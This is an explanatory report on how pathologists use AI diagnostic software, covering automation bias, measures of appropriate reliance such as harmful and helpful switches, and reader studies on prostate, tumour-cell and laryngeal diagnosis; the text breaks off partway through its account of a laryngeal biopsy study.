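# Training Pathologists to Recognise AI Errors: Evidence on Calibrated Trust in Diagnostic Recommendations

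## AI in the pathology laboratory and what calibrated trust means

Pathology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from tissue, cells and body fluids. When a surgeon removes a lump or a urologist takes a needle sample from a prostate, a pathologist decides whether the tissue contains cancer and, if so, what kind and how aggressive it is. Treatment depends heavily on the answer. Pathologists have used microscopes for this work for well over a century, but many now view the tissue on a screen, and some have software that proposes a diagnosis, grade or cell count. The software is usually right, but the pathologist signs the report and so has to notice when it is wrong. Calibrated trust means relying on the AI in the kinds of case where it is likely to be right and not where it is likely to be wrong. This is difficult because wrong answers look much like right ones on the screen.

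### From needle to report

When a urologist suspects prostate cancer, they use a hollow needle to remove thin cylinders of tissue called cores. A case usually has 12 to 18 cores, according to *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a test of a system that grades prostate cancer. Laboratory technicians soak the cores in formalin, set them in wax, cut slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stain them with two dyes that turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. Digital laboratories then scan the glass slides to produce high-resolution digital images, called whole-slide images, which both the pathologist and the AI analyse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first authorised a whole-slide imaging system for primary diagnosis in 2017, according to *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* (Polit,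 Bahmad and colleagues, 2026).

A slide scan may contain defects before an AI model analyses it. Leica Biosystems, a scanner manufacturer, sells software that checks for six common ones, including air bubbles, pen marks and out-of-focus regions, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to Leica Biosystems' Digital Pathology Products* (2026). A model trained on few examples of pen marks may fail to recognise one that an experienced pathologist would.

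The pathologist goes through the images at low magnification and zooms in on glands that look wrong. In doubtful cases, they order immunohistochemistry, an extra stain that picks out a particular protein. If there is cancer, they give it a Gleason grade, which describes how much the structure of the tumour's glands differs from normal. They then condense this into a grade group from 1 (least aggressive) to 5. They also measure the length of the cancer and estimate how much of the core it fills. Then they sign the report, a step called sign-out, and it goes to the urologist.

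### What the software puts on the screen

Galen Second Read, from Ibex Medical Analytics, is a convenient example because FDA (2025) describes how it works step by step. (Ibex has since renamed it Ibex Prostate Detect, as Clarke reports in *FDA grants 510(k) clearance to AI-powered prostate cancer diagnostic* (2025).) For each slide, the software calculates how much tissue the image contains and how much of it is blurred. If both figures fall within set limits, a neural network calculates a score for the likelihood of adenocarcinoma, the most common kind of prostate cancer, and the software flags the slide if the score is above a fixed threshold. A pathologist who opens a flagged slide sees the score and a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the suspicious area that they can fade or switch off. The software shows neither for a slide below the threshold, so the pathologist cannot tell from the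 software whether it scored just below the threshold or far below it.

Other products show less information, or a different kind. Paige Prostate, an earlier program, labels a slide as suspicious or not and marks the single point most likely to be cancer. The system in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* colours in the Gleason patterns and suggests a grade group. In breast cancer, the output is often a number or a category. LabMedica's *AI Digital Pathology Platform Standardizes IHC Scoring in Breast Cancer* describes Ibex's stain-reading software, which replaces the manual count for Ki67, a protein found in dividing cells, and scores HER2, a protein that guides the choice of drugs.

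Some tools add a confidence score, a number meant to indicate how likely the model's output is to be correct. A cancer-likelihood score can serve the same purpose if the reader knows how to interpret it. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.97 indicates high confidence that cancer is present, 0.03 indicates high confidence that it is absent, and 0.5 indicates low confidence either way. However, 90% of slides that score 0.9 do not necessarily contain cancer.

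### Before the diagnosis, after it, or after sign-out

Albert (2025) reports in the magazine *CAP Today* that at the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston, Ibex's software analyses slides overnight and sorts them by likelihood of cancer. In the morning Vidarshi Muthukumarana, who reads prostate cases there, opens only the slides with a medium or high likelihood, to see which need extra stains before the late-morning ordering deadline. She estimates that this has halved her triage time. She later reads every slide, but by then she already knows how the software ranked them. Her department chair, Harshwardhan Thaker, calls the model a "second look" tool. The term is fair in that pathologists are responsible and can overrule the model, but it is wrong about the order of events, because the software analyses the slides before the pathologist does. People designing training should therefore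 observe how a department uses a tool rather than rely on its description.

In FDA's description of Paige Prostate, the pathologist reviews the slide and reaches a diagnosis before activating the software. This takes more time, but having an unaided diagnosis first makes the AI's effect visible.

A department can also use AI to check cases that a pathologist has already read. FDA cleared Galen Second Read only for cases that a pathologist has called benign. That wording doesn't require the report to be signed, but a laboratory that runs the check after sign-out has to amend the report if the diagnosis changes, and the urologist may already have read it. Because the AI checks only benign cases, it can prompt a pathologist to add a cancer diagnosis but not to remove one. In the company's study with twelve pathologists, second looks at flagged slides corrected 41 of 113 missed positives and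 overturned 36 of 1,027 correct benign readings.

British pathologists have tried two of these reading orders on live cases. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, studied Paige's software at three National Health Service (NHS) centres. The review *Robot-assisted biopsy a bibliometric analysis of global trends, hotspots, and emerging frontiers* gives the main figures, from 1,613 cases. When pathologists consulted the AI after a first diagnosis, they changed the diagnosis or grade in 5.4% of patients, and in 1.3% the change could affect treatment. When they read with the AI from the start, the mean time to a report fell by 30.1 hours. Busy departments will be drawn to this faster arrangement, but it leaves no record of the diagnosis the pathologist would have made alone.

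### What is authorised and in use in late 2026

In the United States, FDA had authorised 51 AI devices in pathology-related fields by 28 April 2026, according to a count by the consultancy Innolitics in *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026). Only seven analyse whole-slide images; most of the others are blood analysers and molecular tests. Four of the seven are stain-scoring systems from 2004 to 2009. The other three are for prostate cancer: Paige Prostate, Galen Second Read and ArteraAI Prostate. FDA announced Paige Prostate in 2021 as the first AI software to point to a suspicious area on a biopsy image. ArteraAI Prostate predicts how a cancer will respond to treatment and does not look for cancer. ArteraAI Breast, a prognosis tool for breast cancer, followed on 4 May, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). In August, Leica announced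 clearance of its scan-checking software.

Companies sell many other products for research use only. In September 2026, Leica added Paige's prostate suite and a detector for more than 40 cancer types to its online store, neither for diagnostic use, according to Imaging Technology News in *Leica Biosystems Adds Pathology Products to AI Store* (2026). In that store, the restriction applies even to the suite's detection program. FDA's authorisation of Paige Prostate covers images from a Philips scanner, viewed in Paige's own software. Regulators elsewhere have allowed more products. According to LabMedica, Ibex's platform includes products with European certification and registrations in Britain, Australia, Brazil and Israel, but only one product cleared in the United States.

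Some laboratories already use AI routinely. Besides Galveston, Albert describes the University of Pittsburgh, where staff run daily controls on a program that quantifies stains and monthly checks on others, including one that finds acid-fast bacilli (the group that causes tuberculosis) and one that assists with prostate cancer. CorePlus, a Puerto Rican laboratory, uses ArteraAI Prostate routinely, according to Imaging Technology News' *CorePlus Integrates Prostate Cancer Risk Stratification Tool into Digital Pathology Diagnostic Workflow* (2026). In England, pathologists used Paige's software in real time on the biopsies of more than 1,000 men, but as part of an evaluation, according to the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026). Innolitics says most American laboratories still make their primary diagnoses from glass slides,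 so they cannot use any of these tools for ordinary cases.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s, in research on pilots and cockpit computers. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses something because the automation raised no alert. For example, a pathologist might pass quickly over an unflagged biopsy core and miss a tiny cancer they would have caught alone. In a commission error, a person accepts a wrong answer from the automation. For example, a heatmap might highlight harmless glands that mimic cancer, and a pathologist who would otherwise have called them benign calls them malignant.

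Both have a counterpart in the laboratory. *Human–machine interaction in computational cancer pathology* (Syrnioti, Polónia and colleagues, 2024) warns that pathologists who have long used a good tool may concentrate on what it highlights and overlook small features elsewhere. The paper also cites a prostate study in which pathologists, in a small number of cases, changed a correct reading to an incorrect one after inaccurate AI output, which is a harmful switch. In a helpful switch, the pathologist corrects a wrong unaided diagnosis after correct advice. The order of reading affects which errors can occur. Pathologists who finish the diagnosis before seeing any AI output cannot skip a core because the software left it unflagged, although they may read less carefully if they expect the software to catch what they miss.

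Evidence that clinicians sometimes follow wrong computer advice predates these tools in pathology. A 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues reported that clinicians switched from a correct decision to a wrong one after receiving advice in 6 to 11% of cases. Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review cites a 26% higher risk of a wrong decision when the computer's advice is wrong. This increase is relative, so if clinicians working alone would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, they would get about 25 wrong with incorrect advice. Both reviews cover computerised decision support in general, so they establish that clinicians are susceptible but provide little evidence of how often a pathologist reading a whole-slide image will follow wrong advice.

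### Reliance, and why more trust is not better trust

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right, as when a pathologist dismisses a flag over a real cancer. Both terms describe outcomes, whereas automation bias is one possible cause of over-reliance. A pathologist may instead accept a wrong answer because they would have made the same mistake alone. Researchers can distinguish these cases only if they know what the pathologist would have diagnosed without the AI.

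Pathologists have calibrated trust in an AI when they rely on it more for the kinds of case it usually gets right and less for those it often gets wrong. This is easy to confuse with a high level of trust. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 slides and gets 900 right. Sixty of its 100 errors occur on the 100 slides where the needle has crushed the tissue, and the other 40 are scattered over the remaining 900. Crushed tissue is then a failure mode, a describable kind of case in which the AI errs more often than usual. One pathologist accepts nine answers in ten regardless of the slide's condition, so she accepts 90 wrong answers and rejects 90 right ones. Her colleague accepts every answer on ordinary slides and rejects every answer on crushed tissue. He also accepts nine in ten, but he accepts only 40 wrong answers and rejects only 40 right ones. The two might well give the same answer if asked how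 much they trust the software, although his trust is better calibrated.

If a general warning makes the first pathologist more suspicious of every answer, and she accepts only eight in ten, the same arithmetic has her accepting 80 wrong answers instead of 90 but rejecting 180 right ones instead of 90.

Real readers differ in this way too. In the Galen Second Read study, one pathologist corrected eight of nine missed positives after seeing the AI's flags but also overturned 11 of 86 correct benign readings. Another corrected six of 17 and overturned none of 93. The first was more willing to follow the software. It is hard to say whether the second was better at judging it, because FDA's figures do not separate the cancers the software failed to flag from the flags the pathologist dismissed.

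Experience with a good tool tends to raise pathologists' average trust in it but may not improve their calibration. Muthukumarana told Albert that the Galveston software "hasn't missed any cancers, at least for me". In the department's own test, the software likewise ranked none of 104 malignant slides as low likelihood. But that result is still compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 3%, and pathologists can't use a clean record to predict which slides the software will miss. To do that, they need a mental model, a working idea of when the AI is right and when it errs, and to build one they need someone to show them errors.

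Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experimental work in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". If this is entirely true, a course on AI errors would not help pathologists. But the colleague in the example, though still prone to this bias, knows one fact about one model and acts on it when he sees crushed tissue. Can a department teach its pathologists such facts about the AI they use, and will knowing them change their decisions?

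## How to measure whether pathologists accept and override the right recommendations

To find out whether a course on AI errors changes decisions, a department needs to know what the pathologist diagnosed alone in each test case, what the AI proposed, what the pathologist finally decided, and the reference diagnosis, which is the answer the study counts as correct and is usually the consensus of specialist pathologists. The most common measure is overall accuracy, the share of final diagnoses that are correct. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found that 16 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used it. Overall accuracy is useful, but it can rise while pathologists get no better at telling good advice from bad.

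### Why accuracy is not enough

A hypothetical pathologist reads 200 biopsies, each either cancer or benign, first alone and then with an AI. The AI is wrong in 20 cases. On her own, she gets 14 of those right, but after seeing the AI's answer she switches to the wrong one in 6 of the 14. The AI is right in the other 180. On her own, she gets 18 of those wrong, and she accepts the AI's correction in 9 of the 18.

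| Pathologist alone | AI | Final diagnosis | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 162 | Agreement on the right answer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 9 | Helpful switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 | Right advice rejected |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | Wrong advice rejected |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Harmful switch |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Shared error |

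Her accuracy rises from 88% (176 cases) to 89.5% (179 cases) because she makes nine helpful switches and six harmful ones. A colleague who made three helpful switches and no harmful ones would also reach 89.5%. So would one who followed the AI in all but one disagreement and made 17 helpful switches and 14 harmful ones. These two colleagues need opposite advice despite their identical accuracy, because the first hardly uses the AI and the second hardly checks it.

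How often pathologists agree with the AI is no better a guide, as the example of the two who both accepted nine answers in ten shows. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) calculate in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* how much accuracy can vary at a single acceptance rate. If an AI is right in seven decisions out of ten, a person who accepts seven of its recommendations can be correct in anywhere from 40% to 100% of the decisions.

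Researchers have to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations that accompany AI advice. The explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants overrode less of the wrong advice with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). The experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped people distinguish right advice from wrong.

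### Three denominators for the same six switches

The six harmful switches are 3% of all 200 cases, 30% of the AI's 20 errors, and 43% of the 14 cases where a harmful switch was possible because the pathologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. All three percentages are correct, but they measure different things.

The head of a laboratory can use the 3% to see how many patients are affected, but the figure depends heavily on how often the AI errs. If the AI had made 40 errors and the pathologist had behaved as before, the figure would have doubled to 6%.

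The 30% indicates how much damage an AI error does once it occurs, which matters to someone deciding whether to use a model with a known weakness. But it also depends on the pathologist's skill, and can make a weaker pathologist look better. Suppose a weaker pathologist was right on her own in only 7 of the 20 cases and gave way to the AI in 3 of those 7. She would score 15%, and would look twice as resistant to bad advice because she had fewer correct diagnoses to lose.

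The 43% is the figure to use for judging training. It is the share of correct diagnoses that the pathologist abandoned when the AI contradicted them, and a course on AI errors should lower it. But it is based on only 14 cases, so one switch more or less changes it by seven points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 21% to 67%. A single pathologist's rate is therefore too uncertain to act on.

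Published rates often use the first denominator. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images and reported harmful switches in about 7% of all AI-assisted estimates. That 7% is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, so it can't be compared directly with the 43% above.

The same applies to helpful switches. The nine in the example are 4.5% of all cases, 5% of the cases the AI got right, and 50% of the 18 cases in which the pathologist was initially wrong and the AI was right.

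### Measures of appropriate reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) pairs the two conditional rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that a person fixes after correct advice, here 9/18, or 50%. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that a person keeps despite wrong advice, here 8/14, or 57%, which is 100% minus the 43% harmful switch rate.

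The two measures leave out the 168 cases in which the pathologist and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell from them whether she was relying on the AI or on her own judgement. Over-reliance as usually defined would be 12 out of 20, or 60%, because it includes the six errors she and the AI shared. That rate is a fair measure of how many AI errors she missed, but it overstates how many errors the AI caused her to make.

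The two rates should be reported together, because someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. A good check is to compare the pathologist with someone who switches to the AI's answer at random. She switched in 15 of her 32 disagreements with the AI. If she had chosen those 15 at random, she would have made on average 8.4 helpful switches and 6.6 harmful ones. She made nine and six, so she showed almost no ability to tell when the AI was right. Her accuracy rose mainly because the AI was right in slightly more of the disagreements than she was.

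In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance stayed at about 70%. Accuracy with AI did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

Schemmer and colleagues also set a stricter test, calling reliance appropriate only if the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The pathologist in the example fails this test, because the AI alone scores 90%. The test is a sensible goal but an awkward pass mark for a course because, as Schemmer and colleagues note, some AI errors follow no pattern a person could learn. If most of a model's errors are of that kind, even an excellent course may not enable pathologists to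 outperform the model.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish following the AI too often or too seldom overall from following it in the wrong cases. A course would treat these two faults differently. Their framework defines the level of reliance only over disagreements, so the pathologist's level is 15/32, or 47%. Suppose, for simplicity, that a perfect judge could recognise every right recommendation and so get all 32 disagreements right. If that judge had to follow the AI exactly 15 times, as the pathologist did, 29 would be right. The pathologist got 17. Three of her 15 errors therefore come from following the AI too seldom and 12 from following it in the wrong cases, so telling her to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would do little. Perfect recognition isn't possible on real slides, and Guo and colleagues compare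 people with the best performance the available information permits.

The literature also uses several other measures, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for some of them. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's (183/200, or 91.5%). The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer (the same 47% as above). Unlike these two, accuracy under initial disagreement takes account of who was right, and here it is 17/32, or 53%. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes another approach, called "technology dominance", which uses odds ratios instead of proportions. Its term for a harmful switch is "detrimental over-reliance".

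### Estimates on a scale

Switches are easy to count when the answer is yes or no. Many pathology tasks end in a number, such as the percentage of tumour cells or of cells that stain for Ki67, and a pathologist may move part of the way towards the AI. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, the AI proposes 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight given to the AI's advice is (30 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

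Rosbach and colleagues describe several situations in which the measure breaks down. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. If a pathologist starts at 20%, receives advice of 40%, and overshoots to 50%, the weight is 1.5. If the same advice prompts a move down to 10%, the weight is −0.5. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, which hides these odd reactions. When the first estimate is 20% and the advice is 21%, a meaningless one-point drift counts as complete adoption.

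A normalised version keeps every value between 0 and 1:

normalised weight = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, not its direction. For the move from 20% to 30%, the result is again 0.5. But the result is 0.25 both for a cautious move towards the advice, from 20% to 25% (5/(15 + 5)), and for a move away from it, from 20% to 10% (10/(30 + 10)). The version also gives no result when all three numbers are the same. If the first estimate equals the advice and the pathologist then changes that estimate, the result is 0.5 whatever the change.

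Regression avoids the division. The analyst pools all the readings and finds the weights on the first estimate and the advice that best predict the final estimate. This is usually the better method, but the two weights are hard to separate when the pathologist and the AI tend to give similar estimates, as they will if both read the same image competently.

These formulas leave out the reference diagnosis, so they can't show whether a pathologist was right to change an estimate. One remedy is to count an estimate as correct if it falls on the same side of a treatment or testing threshold as the reference. Rosbach and colleagues did this with a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. By that rule, the change from 20% to 30% is a harmful switch if the true figure is 18% and a helpful one if it is 35%, although the weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases.

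### Who is more likely to be right in a disagreement

So far the measures describe what pathologists did. To judge what they should have done, one needs to know how likely the AI is to be right when the two disagree. In a yes/no question exactly one of them is right. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the pathologist's, and suppose that their errors are independent, so that a case one gets wrong is no harder for the other. The AI is right and the pathologist wrong with probability a(1 − h). The reverse has probability h(1 − a). Given a disagreement, then:

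probability that the AI is right = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

If a pathologist is 90% accurate and an AI is 95% accurate, the AI is right in 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045) = 0.68 of their disagreements, so she should lean towards it, though not heavily. If the slide shows crushed tissue, and the AI is only 60% accurate on such slides while she is still 90% accurate, the AI is right in 0.06/(0.06 + 0.36) = 0.14 of disagreements, and she should normally keep her own answer. This arithmetic underlies the claim in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) that knowing when the AI errs lets a person decide when to accept its recommendation and when to override it.

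The example assumes that her accuracy stays at 90%, but it may not, because crushed tissue is hard for people too. If her accuracy there falls to 65%, the AI is right in 45% of their disagreements, and a course would be wrong to teach her to override it confidently. A department therefore has to measure both its pathologists' accuracy and the AI's in each failure mode.

In practice, errors are correlated mainly because some cases are hard for both the pathologist and the AI. In the 200-case example, the pathologist is wrong in 10% of the cases the AI gets right and in 30% of those it gets wrong. Independence would predict two or three shared errors, but there are six. This correlation makes agreement less reassuring than it seems, because the two are more often wrong together. It also makes the formula's probability wrong, but whichever of the two is more accurate on that kind of case is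 still more likely to be right when they disagree. If the AI is 95% accurate and the pathologist 90%, independence implies that both are wrong in 0.5% of cases and the AI is right in 68% of disagreements. If both are instead wrong in 3.5% of cases, the AI is right in 81% of disagreements. A department with enough past cases can skip the formula and count how often each was right when they disagreed.

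A pathologist who applies the rule and follows the AI in ordinary disagreements, where it is right 68% of the time, will still make a harmful switch in the other 32%. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be correct, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. A harmful switch on an ordinary slide may just be bad luck, but one on crushed tissue, after a course that covered crushed tissue, is evidence against the course. Evaluators should report the rates separately for the failure modes they taught and for everything else.

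### When a missed cancer is worse than a false one

The diagnosis more likely to be right is not always the safer choice, because one error can do more harm than the other. If missing a cancer does four times as much harm as diagnosing one that is not there, calling cancer is the better choice whenever its probability exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. In an ordinary disagreement where the pathologist sees cancer and the AI does not, the AI is right with probability 0.68, so the chance of cancer is 0.32. She should keep her diagnosis of cancer even though the AI is probably right. On crushed tissue, where the AI flags cancer and she sees none, the chance of cancer is 0.14 and she should stay with benign. If a missed cancer were nine times as harmful as a false diagnosis, the threshold would drop to 0.10 and she should take the AI's flag seriously even on crushed tissue.

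These figures assume that half the cases are cancers and that each reader is equally accurate on cancerous and benign tissue. If only 20% of cases are cancers, the chance that the AI is right when it flags a case the pathologist reads as benign falls from 0.68 to 0.35. A department should use separate figures for flags and for all-clears. The pathologist can also order an extra stain or ask a colleague, and the calculation helps to decide which disagreements justify the delay.

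Some errors do more harm than others, which also affects how a study is scored. A plain count of switches gives every switch the same weight, whereas Guo and colleagues score each decision by its payoff. Under their method, a wrong choice between two nearly equal options lowers the score only slightly, and a missed cancer can lower it more than several false cancer diagnoses.

### Four ways to collect the data

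In a crossover reader study, the same pathologists read the same cases with and without AI, with a gap of some weeks meant to let them forget the cases. This gives a genuine unaided diagnosis, and the AI session can follow the department's real workflow, even if the AI's output is on screen from the start. However, anything else that changes between the two readings looks like an effect of the AI. FDA warns about such session effects in its guidance on detection software for radiology, which is a useful model although it does not cover pathology. It helps to have half the readers start with the AI and half without it. Rosbach and colleagues always ran the unaided round first and the AI round two weeks later, so the effects of practice and AI assistance are hard to separate in their data.

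In same-session reading, the pathologist commits to a diagnosis, sees the AI's output and may revise the diagnosis minutes later. Raees and Papangelis found this kind of step-by-step design in 20 of their 22 studies. It gives the clearest record of a switch, but Schoeffer and colleagues note that people who have just committed to an answer may stick with it, which would make both helpful and harmful switches look rarer than they are. The design also misses the omission errors that AI-first reading tends to produce, so it is a poor fit for a department like the one in Galveston.

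Both designs need enough AI errors to study, and good models make few. An AI that errs in 2% of cases would make about 20 errors in 1,000 cases. Investigators therefore seed the test set with wrong outputs, using cases the model really got wrong or errors they invent. Real errors are better, because invented ones may be easier to spot or may fall where the model never errs. Seeding may also change how readers behave. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the AI was normally 86% accurate, but the investigators chose reviews so that it was wrong in half of them. Readers who notice that many errors may come to distrust all the AI's recommendations. FDA cautions that enriching a test set with abnormal or difficult cases will probably change how readers perform. In such a set, the share of all cases with harmful switches does not show how often they would happen in routine practice, and even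 the conditional rates may be too favourable.

Routine logs avoid the artificial setting. If pathologists diagnose alone first and the software records that diagnosis, the AI's output and the signed diagnosis, a department can follow thousands of real decisions at little cost. But the log has no reference diagnosis. The British evaluation, for example, found a 5.4% rate of changed diagnoses and grades, but readers cannot tell from that rate how many of the changes were right. A panel can review the disagreements, but it will miss errors shared by the pathologist and the AI unless it also reviews a sample of the agreements.

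The most practical way to judge a course is probably to have pathologists read a test set seeded with real model errors, in the order their department uses, and then check logs to see whether the behaviour lasts.

### Pathologists also disagree with themselves

A pathologist who calls a slide benign in March and malignant in April, after seeing an AI flag, might have changed her diagnosis even without the flag. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026), pathologists working without AI scored slides for PD-L1, a protein that guides the choice of immunotherapy, and scored 15 of the same cases again the next day under different labels. The two readings fell on different sides of the 1% cut-off in 4.1% of 4,441 pairs, and on different sides of the 50% cut-off in 8.6%. The organisers had chosen many cases near the cut-offs, so routine slides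 would probably produce less disagreement. Longer gaps and harder diagnoses can produce far more. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier work in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies after six months and agreed with their own first diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of benign cases with atypia (abnormal-looking cells).

These rates are as large as many of the effects that reader studies report. A crossover study without a control will count some ordinary changes of mind as harmful switches. It will also overcount helpful switches, because these can only happen in cases the pathologist first got wrong, and a second reading of a borderline slide will often be right by chance.

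The remedy is a control group that reads the same cases twice, at the same interval, without AI either time. If control readers who began with the right diagnosis abandoned it 15% of the time in the 14 cases where a harmful switch was possible, the AI would account for roughly 28 of the 43 percentage points. Rosbach and colleagues had no such group, so an unknown part of their 7% may be readers disagreeing with their own earlier diagnoses. This is less of a problem when both readings take place in the same session, but an invitation to reconsider may itself prompt changes, so control readers should get the invitation without the advice. A trial of a course also needs to compare trained and untrained pathologists who both read with the AI.

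### Why not simply ask whether they trust it?

A department could hand out a trust questionnaire before and after a course in ten minutes, but trusting an AI is different from relying on it, because people can follow advice they distrust, for instance when they are short of time. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers about trusting and relying on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed it (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in following. That correlation covers all the advice they followed, not just the correct advice.

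In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, explanations barely changed people's average trust, which was 4.45 out of 7 without them and 4.40 with them. But the share of wrong first answers that people corrected after right advice rose by nine percentage points. A trust questionnaire alone would have missed this improvement. The opposite can presumably happen too, with pathologists leaving a course more wary of the AI but still accepting the same wrong answers.

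Specific questions are still useful. Asking pathologists to name the kinds of slide on which the model tends to err, or to predict its answer on a few examples, tests their mental model of it. Pathologists who can't name the failure modes after a course haven't learned them, but even those who have may still fail to act on them when diagnosing cases.

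## What pathologists do when the AI is wrong

Many investigators measure only a model's own accuracy, which doesn't show how pathologists respond to its errors. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, for example, compares a prostate model with the consensus of 11 pathologists who read slides without its help. In each of three experiments from 2025 and 2026, pathologists worked with a real model that made its own mistakes, and the investigators reported what happened when it was wrong. In all three, the pathologists did better on average with AI, but some gave up correct answers after wrong advice. They also rejected correct advice, and in the two experiments that involved diagnosis, this appears to have led to more wrong answers than abandoning correct answers did.

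### Estimating tumour cells

Before a laboratory sequences a tumour's DNA, someone has to judge what share of the cells in the sample are tumour cells, because too much normal DNA can hide a mutation. Pathologists usually judge this by eye, and their estimates vary widely. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches of breast and bowel tumours. At least two weeks later, they estimated it again with a model's estimate on the screen, along with marks on the cells it had detected and example images meant to explain its output. In each round, they worked against a ten-second countdown for half the patches.

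Rosbach and colleagues trained the model on one collection of breast images but took the test patches from three collections. The model was very accurate on about half of the patches and made substantial errors on the rest, so participants received far more bad advice than a product on the market should give.

With the model's help, the participants' average distance from the reference figure fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when Rosbach and colleagues checked which side of the 25% sequencing threshold each estimate fell on, they found 38 harmful switches and 29 helpful ones in 560 AI-assisted readings. Average error can fall even when harmful switches outnumber helpful ones. A pathologist who moves from 70% to 55% when the true figure is 50% removes most of her error without crossing the threshold. If she moves from 22% to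 28% when the true figure is 20%, she adds only six points of error but makes a harmful switch, and the laboratory may then sequence a sample with too few tumour cells and miss a mutation.

The figures of 38 and 29 also do not show that participants were worse at resisting bad advice than at using good advice, because Rosbach and colleagues do not report how many readings offered a chance to do each. If most first estimates were already on the right side of the threshold, participants had more correct answers to abandon than wrong ones to fix.

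In a regression on all the readings, participants gave their own first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure a weight of 0.44. In an appendix, Rosbach and colleagues split the readings by which of the two was closer to the reference. The weight on the AI was 0.74 when the AI was closer and 0.30 when it was further off. The participants therefore seem to have had some sense of when the advice was poor, but they still moved towards it. With these weights, someone who first estimated 20% and then saw a less accurate AI figure of 40% would typically finish at about 27%, on the other side of the threshold.

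Part of that apparent judgement may be an artefact, because no group read the patches twice without AI. A participant whose first estimate was unusually far off would probably have come closer to the truth on a second look even without AI, and so closer to an accurate AI figure, but the regression counts that movement as an effect of the AI.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, examines cases in which the AI repeats the pathologist's own mistake. It used the same design, again with 28 participants and 20 patches. Participants followed the AI more closely when its figure was near their own mistaken estimate, and they became more confident when the two figures agreed. A count of harmful switches misses these cases because the first answer was already wrong. Some of the apparent influence may be arithmetic, since anyone who repeats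 a first estimate will finish near an AI figure that was close to it. The added confidence is more worrying, because a confident pathologist has less reason to order another stain or consult a colleague. The paper also describes an experiment by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurrent ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong decision once the AI had confirmed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all the errors.

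### Carcinomas missed in the larynx

The lining of the larynx can change from normal tissue through low-grade and high-grade dysplasia, which are precancerous, to invasive carcinoma. Pathologists have no special stain to separate these stages and often disagree about them. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists from different French hospitals sorted 115 biopsies into these four categories. Each pathologist read all the slides with and without AI, in random order, at least two weeks apart. In the AI round, they saw the model's category, a heatmap and a confidence score, shown as a percentage and as "high" or "low". The score was based on the gap in probability between the model's top two categories, so a low score meant that the second was nearly as probable as the first.

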